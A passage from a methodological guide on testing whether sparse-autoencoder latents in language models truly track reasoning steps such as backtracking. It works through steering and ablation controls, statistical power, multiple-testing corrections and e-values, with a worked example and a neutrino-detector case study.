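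The 7-point gain in accuracy comes from a separate experiment on solutions that were already wrong. The researchers added "wait" and let the model continue, with or without steering. On MATH-500, the Llama model corrected 33% of the errors with steering and 21% with "wait" alone. Since the sample contained no correct solutions, we can't tell how many correct solutions the same steering would have made wrong.

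The researchers also subtracted a latent for checking a result by another method, and such checks fell from 13 to 9 per answer on AIME 2024. But answers shortened from about 14,000 to 12,000 tokens, so checks per 1,000 tokens fell by only about 19%. Accuracy went from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

*RealControlBench* (2026) lists several more methods that steer reasoning, including SEAL, which shortens traces while improving accuracy. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* also used steering to induce backtracking. Galichin and colleagues reported accuracy gains that may be partly due to chance.

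The successes and failures differ in how the researchers chose their directions. The SAE-steering study chose latents by their effect when added, while the puzzle study chose them by activation and Yuan and colleagues chose them by prediction. In the SAE-steering study, 61% of the latents that passed its word filter could control a strategy in the Llama model, compared with 33% of an equal number chosen by ReasonScore. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues. The goals also differed, and making a model try another approach is easier than making it find the right answer.

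### Controls for an intervention

Changing a model's activations almost always changes its output somehow, so the team needs to make comparable changes with other latents to show that the effect is specific to the candidate.

A latent picked at random from the dictionary is a poor control for ablation, because it is usually inactive and removing it does nothing. The controls should be active about as often as the candidate, in similar places, and removing them should change the activations by a similar amount. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* comes close to this. It ablated the latents that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, and compared them with:

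- equally many random latents that were active in only one of the two cases;
- random latents that were active only in the direct answer;
- latents from that second group, chosen so that removing them changed the activations by a similar amount;
- the latents with the highest activations.

Ablating the shared latents greatly reduced the probability of the answer, while the three random controls had almost no effect. But ablating the most active latents reduced the probability slightly more than ablating the shared ones. The shared latents may therefore matter mainly because they include the most active ones, although the third control is evidence against this.

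For the invented candidate, the team could draw 99 control latents that, like the candidate, are active in about 316 of the 20,000 sentences and contribute about as much to the activations. If intervening on the candidate reduces backtracking more than intervening on any of the controls, the p-value is 0.01. For steering, the control vectors need to have the same length as the candidate's added vector. Other latents' directions are a fairer comparison than random directions, which may have little effect on any output. Including some latents that are active at "wait" would show whether the candidate has more effect than a detector for that word.

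The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the controls. If the team counted occurrences of "wait", any latent that promotes the word would score well. Counting backtracking sentences is better if the annotator doesn't rely on such cues, and the team should report the rate per 1,000 tokens as well as per trace. A more demanding test is to plant an error in a trace and measure how often the model finds and corrects it.

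The team can also ban the usual cue words, such as "wait", while steering the latent. If the model still abandons failed methods more often, using different words, the latent affects more than vocabulary. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because writing "wait" may be part of how the model reconsiders.

An intervention can damage the model in ways that look like success or failure. A damaged model may restart its calculation repeatedly, which an annotator could count as backtracking, or it may never reach an answer, as probably happened in Ma and colleagues' steering experiment. The SAE-steering study reduced each latent's strength until the output stopped repeating itself, which removes only the most obvious damage. The team should also report how many answers are unfinished or unreadable, what probability the unaltered model assigns to the steered text, and whether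 accuracy drops on tasks that don't require the step.

### When an ablation has no effect

Suppose two latents each add 3 to some internal signal, and the model backtracks whenever the signal exceeds 2. Removing either latent leaves the signal at 3, so the model still backtracks. Removing both stops the backtracking. Ablating one latent at a time would therefore suggest that neither plays a role, although together they are the whole cause.

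The gradient also misses the latents' effect, since a small change to a signal of 6 makes no difference. Steering can reveal it, because adding 3 with either latent makes the model backtrack in a text where both are inactive.

SAE dictionaries are prone to this kind of redundancy because they often contain near-duplicate latents. Guo and colleagues estimated that, for the typical latent they had selected, the rest of the model's activations predicted about 99% of the variance in its score. Much of the same information may therefore remain after an ablation, though this doesn't prove that the model has a backup for each latent. The model can also carry information past the edited layer through its attention to earlier tokens.

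An ablation experiment may also find no effect because it uses too few traces. Suppose the team takes 200 fresh traces, cuts each one just before a backtracking sentence, and lets the model continue with and without the candidate ablated. Without ablation, the model backtracks again in half the traces. If the candidate is essential wherever it is active, ablation lowers this to 35%, a drop of about three standard errors. If it is essential in only half of those cases, the drop is 7.5 points, and the team would fail to detect it about two times in three.

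The team should report a null result with an interval that shows how large an effect it rules out. They should also ablate the candidate together with similar latents, and compare the effect with that of ablating an equally large matched group. If ablating the whole group has no effect either, redundancy within the group can't explain the null result.

### Many interventions, many chances

Intervention experiments have the same multiple-comparisons problem as the search. A team that tests 20 candidates at eight steering strengths runs 160 tests, and if none of the latents has any effect, about eight tests will be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Measuring several outcomes adds more tests, and searching for groups of redundant latents can add far more, because 20 latents form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups.

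The SAE-steering study tested 143 latents in one model and 357 in the other. The 143 average about 29 for each of five strategies. If all 29 had a true success rate of 50%, the best would still score about 64% on 50 solutions by chance. The study avoided this inflation by reporting results from new solutions, though it also used the original 50 to choose each latent's steering strength.

Correcting for the number of tests further reduces the power of small experiments. In the experiment with 200 traces, a drop from 50% to 35% has an 87% chance of being significant if the team tests one candidate, but only about 52% if it corrects for 20. If the team uses matched latents as the null distribution, it needs at least 399 of them to reach the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

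If the team reports the best of eight strengths instead of fixing one on its selection set, it has to try all eight on every control latent and compare the candidate's best result with each control's best result. The team can also check the result by plotting the effect against the strength. A real effect should usually grow with the strength until the output begins to break down, whereas an effect that appears at one strength and vanishes at the next is probably noise.

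## A complete search from labels to verdict, with numbers

The invented team can now run its search from the first label to an ablation. It keeps its 200 search traces and adds 300 traces on new problems, 100 for selection and 200 for confirmation. The confirmation set has 20,000 sentences, about 400 of which show backtracking.

### What the team fixes in advance

Before it computes any scores, the team writes down its choices:

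| Choice | Fixed as |
|---|---|
| Backtracking | The model gives up a method or result and proposes another; giving up without a new plan doesn't count |
| Dictionary | 65,536 latents on one layer |
| Search score | Correlation between a latent's maximum activation in a sentence and the annotator's label |
| Too rare to search | Active in fewer than 10 search sentences |
| Carried forward | 100 latents to selection, 20 to confirmation |
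| Precision test | More than 20% of the sentences that activate the latent backtrack |
| Cue test | Among sentences with "wait", the latent is active more often in those that backtrack |
| Significance level | 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 per candidate on each test |
| Failed search | No candidate passes both tests |

Using two tests requires no further correction because a candidate has to pass both. A latent that doesn't meet one of the conditions has at most a 0.25% chance of passing that condition's test, and so of passing both.

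The last row is easy to leave out, but without it the team can always find something to say about its 20 candidates. Bugaud proposes in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* that researchers register their prediction before the test data exist. The team can do this by generating its confirmation traces only after it has written the table.

### How many firings confirmation needs

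To estimate a proportion $p$ to within $w$ in either direction, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

independent observations. For a precision near one half and a margin of 10 points, that is 96 sentences in which the latent is active.

Firings from the same trace are not independent. Suppose a latent fires three times in each trace where it fires at all, and the backtracking labels of those sentences have an intraclass correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 1.4, so the team needs about 135 firings. For intervals that hold for all 20 candidates together, the team has to replace 1.96 with 3.02, which raises the number to about 320.

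A latent active in 1.6% of sentences, like the candidate from the earlier sections, fires in about 316 of the 20,000 confirmation sentences. One active in 0.2% fires in only 40, and the margin of error for its precision is about 18 percentage points after adjusting for clustering. Getting 135 firings from it would take 675 traces. The extra traces add little labeling work, because people have to label only the sentences in which the latent is active.

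The team decides to label 135 random firings per candidate, or all of them if there are fewer. With clustering allowed for, a candidate needs about 43 backtracking sentences among its 135 to pass the precision test. A candidate with a true precision of 38% has a 90% chance of passing.

### Search and selection

The team's annotator is the language model that bases its flags on the word "wait", so more than half of its 712 flags are wrong, but the team doesn't know this yet.

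The 100 latents with the highest correlations go on to the selection set, where people label 20 random firings of each. The team keeps the 20 latents with the highest precision. From these labels, the team also learns that the annotator flags nearly every "wait", so it adds counterexamples to the annotator's prompt for later use. This is a legitimate use of the selection set and can't bias the confirmation tests, because those rely on people's labels.

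Twenty firings give only a rough estimate of a latent's precision. If the true precision is 10%, there is a 1.1% chance that at least 6 of the 20 sentences backtrack. Among 100 such latents, about one will appear at least three times as precise as it is.

### Three latents

The table follows three of the 20 candidates.

| | Latent 812 | Latent 20417 | Latent 51330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the annotator's labels, search set | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
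| Selection: firings that backtrack | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Confirmation: firings that backtrack | 9 of 94 | 49 of 135 | 53 of 135 |
| Active in "wait" sentences that backtrack | not needed | 38 of 78 | 22 of 78 |
| Active in "wait" sentences that don't | not needed | 62 of 122 | 2 of 122 |
| Outcome | Doesn't replicate | Explained by its cue | Goes on to ablation |

Latent 812 is active when the model rereads the question. In the search set, it fired in 90 sentences, and the annotator flagged the 40 that contained "wait". It then passed selection because of chance variation in the sample. Its precision is about 10% on new problems labeled by people.

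Latent 20417 replicates well, and its precision of 36% is 18 times the base rate. A team that stopped here would report a backtracking latent, but the cue test shows that the word "wait" explains most of its activity. For this test, people labeled 200 random sentences containing "wait", and the latent is active in about half of those that backtrack and about half of those that don't. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +12 percentage points, so the latent could still be slightly more active in backtracking sentences.

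Latent 51330 passes both tests. Among the "wait" sentences, it is active in 28% of those that backtrack and 2% of the others, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Its search score was less than a third of the cue latent's, so a team that studied only the top few latents would have missed it.

The team also writes 100 sets of four matched sentences, one for each combination of with or without "wait" and with or without backtracking. Latent 51330 is active in 31 and 27 of the 100 sentences in the two versions with backtracking, and in 3 and 2 of the 100 in the two versions without it.

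Of the 20 candidates, nine pass the precision test and four of those also pass the cue test.

### Ablation against matched latents

About 150 of the confirmation traces contain a backtracking sentence. The team cuts each of these traces just before a backtracking sentence and has the model write the next sentence four times, which gives about 600 continuations. It repeats this with latent 51330 ablated, then with each of 99 control latents ablated instead. The controls fire about as often as latent 51330 and contribute about as much to the activations. The annotator with the improved prompt labels the continuations.

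| Ablated latent | Continuations that backtrack |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 99 matched controls, one at a time | 46% to 54% |
| Latent 51330 | 41% |

No control lowers backtracking as much, so the p-value is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 for the four candidates that reached this stage. Backtracking drops by 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 15. The largest drop possible for a latent that misses 70% of backtracking sentences is 15 points. The share of continuations that check a result barely changes, so the ablation hasn't simply damaged the model. People who don't know which model wrote each continuation label 300 from the ablated model and 300 from the unaltered one, and they find a similar gap.

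The other three candidates stay within the range of their controls. The team can report them as predictors of backtracking with no demonstrated effect.

Losing candidates at this stage is normal. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two small language models and selected 600 latents whose activity was concentrated before a particular next token. On separate data, ablation hurt the prediction of that token more than other predictions for 45% of testable latents, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. Predicting one token is a much simpler role than backtracking, so the share will probably be lower in a search for reasoning features.

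The same study checked whether its ablation test could detect a real effect. As positive controls, it ablated directions taken from the gradient of the token's score, which should matter. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model. In the larger model, ablating these directions often had the wrong effect, so the controls couldn't validate the test, and a latent's failure there is little evidence that it doesn't matter. The invented team would need a similar control before drawing strong conclusions from its three null results.

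### A staged search in particle physics

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) applied much the same sequence outside language models in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They studied PolarBERT, which estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on PolarBERT's summary of each event and looked for latents that track physical properties, such as an event's brightness and how much of its signal may be noise.

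They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets, for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidates, validating them and intervening. They chose the dictionary's size and sparsity by reconstruction quality alone, before using any labels. Each candidate then went through three stages:

1. **Association.** The latent has to separate two classes of event with an AUC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set. The researchers then measure it again on the validation set.
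2. **Selectivity.** It has to stay above 0.75 after they match the two classes on five other properties, including total brightness and the number of light pulses.
3. **Causal relevance.** Removing it has to change the output by a minimum amount, and by at least two standard deviations more than the average of 20 latents with similar firing rates.

They also published the failures. Two of the 13 leading candidates for two concepts met the main criteria. The best candidate was active in bright events with little noise. Its AUC was 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after.

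This latent had almost no effect on the estimated direction. Removing it changed the error by 0.03°, while replacing the model's whole summary with an average changed the output by 56°. The researchers then trained a second output on the same summary to predict how wrong the direction would be. Removing the latent raised that prediction by about 36%. They describe this as a positive control, since dim and noisy events are harder to reconstruct, and it shows that the earlier null result wasn't due to a test that was incapable of detecting an effect.

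They repeated the work with four SAE seeds. The bright-event latent had a counterpart in all four, and removing that counterpart affected the second output every time. But in one seed the counterpart's AUC after matching was 0.74, just below the fixed threshold, so it counts as a failure in that seed. The latent for noisy events met every criterion in only one seed.

For text, the team would match on position, sentence length, problem and cue words. The result for the two outputs also applies to text, because a latent may affect whether the model backtracks without affecting whether its answer is right. The team therefore has to name the behavior it tested.

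Some of the physicists' advantages don't carry over to language models. They computed their labels from detector readings by a fixed formula, so they needed no annotator. Each event gave one activation vector, so they didn't need pooling. Each output depended only on that vector, whereas a language model can carry information past an ablated latent through earlier tokens.

### Checking the data more than once

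If a team labels firings in batches, runs an ordinary test after each batch, and stops once the result is significant, a false positive becomes more likely. Five evenly spaced looks at the 0.05 level raise the chance of one to about 14%.

E-values avoid this problem. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, its probability of reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so the team can reject the null hypothesis when the e-value gets that high.

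One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Say the null is that latent 51330 has a precision of at most 20%. The team starts with 1 unit of play money. Each time people label a firing, it multiplies its money by 2 if the sentence backtracks and by 0.75 if it doesn't. At a precision of exactly 20%, the average factor is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair, and at any lower precision the team loses on average. To reject at the 0.0025 level, it has to reach 400. With 27 backtracking sentences among the first 70, it would have about 570 and could stop. A precision of 38% gets there after about 70 firings on average, roughly half of the planned 135.

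The team may check the money after every label, because the chance of it ever reaching 400 is at most 0.25% if the null is true. The team may also give up on a latent at any time. A latent with a precision of 10%, like latent 812, would typically bring the money below 0.01 within about 25 firings. Each bet must be fair given everything the team has already seen. Betting on several firings from one burst of backtracking would violate this, so it is safer to bet on one random firing per trace.

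The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also has a version for e-values, e-BH, which controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another. For $m$ latents, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(k\alpha)$, and counts the latents with the $k$ largest e-values as discoveries. With 20 candidates and $\alpha$ = 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 400, while four discoveries need at least 100 each.

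*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Khera, builds e-values from paired runs of a model with and without a latent. The test case was GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Of 89 candidate latents, six passed with e-BH at the 0.05 level, and five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with normal copies selected none of the latents on the same data. Normal copies suit SAE latents badly and the two methods test different hypotheses, so this result doesn't show that e-values are more powerful in general. Khera's test also requires a latent to be necessary, so one with a working duplicate would probably fail.

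*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses related mathematics to produce intervals instead of verdicts. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. For a proportion near one half and a margin of 10 percentage points, the simplest version needs about 890 independent observations. If the sample size is fixed in advance, a similar interval needs 185, and the usual approximation gives 96.

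A version based on betting can require far fewer prompts. It needed 102 instead of 1,875 to show that a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 restored at least 90% of the model's normal behavior on the same kind of sentence. Most of the reduction came from scores that were close to 1 and varied little. The invented team would see a much smaller reduction because its precision is near one half, where a proportion varies most. Asiaee also warns that an interval can be valid even if it measures the wrong quantity. A confidence sequence for how well latent 20417 predicts the annotator's flags would be valid, but it wouldn't measure anything about backtracking.

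### What the checks cost

Shuffling labels and generating new traces take little computing time. The ablations take perhaps a few hours on one GPU, and retraining dictionaries takes longer. Most of the work is labeling by hand. The team labels up to 2,000 sentences for selection, 2,700 for the precision test, 200 for the cue test and 600 continuations. At a minute each, that takes about 90 hours.

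The cue test makes the best use of labeling time, because the same 200 labels serve all 20 candidates. Suppose six candidates pass it. If the team had run it first, it could have skipped the precision labels for the other 14, which would have saved labeling up to 1,890 sentences, or more than 30 hours of work.

Strict thresholds are most likely to make a search miss rare latents. Suppose a latent has a true precision of 50% but only 15 independent firings in the confirmation set. To pass the precision test at the 0.0025 level, at least nine of the 15 sentences must backtrack, which has a 30% chance of happening. At an uncorrected 0.05 level, seven would be enough, and the chance would be 70%.

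The cue test can be even harder to pass. Suppose a latent fires in 20 confirmation sentences, all of them backtracking and 12 of them containing "wait". Only 200 of the 600 "wait" sentences are labeled, so about four of those 12 will have labels. Even with no errors, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.022, nearly nine times the threshold. Labeling the other 400 would take seven more hours and lower the p-value to about $10^{-5}$.

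A latent with too little data needs a verdict of "not judged", separate from "rejected". *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* left out 191 of its 600 latents because their tokens were too rare in the test data, and reported that number. If a dictionary splits backtracking among many narrow latents, the unjudged group may contain most of the latents the team was looking for. Lowering the data threshold for all latents would also let in more false findings, so it's better to collect more firings of the promising rare ones.

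### The strongest claim for each level of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that interpretability papers often draw causal conclusions beyond their evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues grade evidence as weak, moderate or stronger for each kind of claim about a latent. The table below starts from each result instead and gives the strongest sentence it supports.

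| Evidence | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| High search score after correction for the whole dictionary | "The latent correlates with this annotator's backtracking label in these traces." |
| Precision confirmed on new problems with people's labels | "The latent predicts backtracking in this model's traces on problems of this kind." |
| Difference remains among sentences that contain the cue | "The word 'wait' doesn't explain the prediction." |
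| Difference remains in rewritten and cue-matched sentences | "The latent tracks backtracking across the wordings we tested." |
| Steering produces more backtracking than matched directions | "Adding this direction can make the model backtrack." |
| Ablation reduces backtracking more than matched latents do | "The latent contributes to this kind of step." |

Passing the test in one row doesn't guarantee passing those in earlier rows. Latent 20417 might well pass the ablation test, since "wait" may help the model reconsider, but it would still be a latent for a word. Only a latent that passes both the wording tests and the ablation, as latent 51330 does, fits the definition of a reasoning feature. Even for latent 51330, the claim covers only some of the model's backtracking. A claim that the model itself contains this unit would also need evidence from new dictionaries.

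Steering ranks below ablation because it can work through a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where researchers edited a direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, while the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer, although the unedited model never used that connection.

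Readers can check which row a result belongs in only if the write-up includes:

- the definition of the step, the annotator's full prompt, and how often people disagreed with it on sentences that contain the cue;
- every layer, dictionary, score and threshold the team tried, including those it dropped;
- which analyses it planned and which it added later, as Guo and colleagues mark for each of theirs;
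- how many latents entered and left each stage, with the unjudged ones counted separately;
- for each reported latent, the number of firings, the number of traces they came from, and precision and recall at the natural base rate, with intervals;
- for each intervention, how the team chose its controls, what the positive control showed, and how large an effect any null result rules out.
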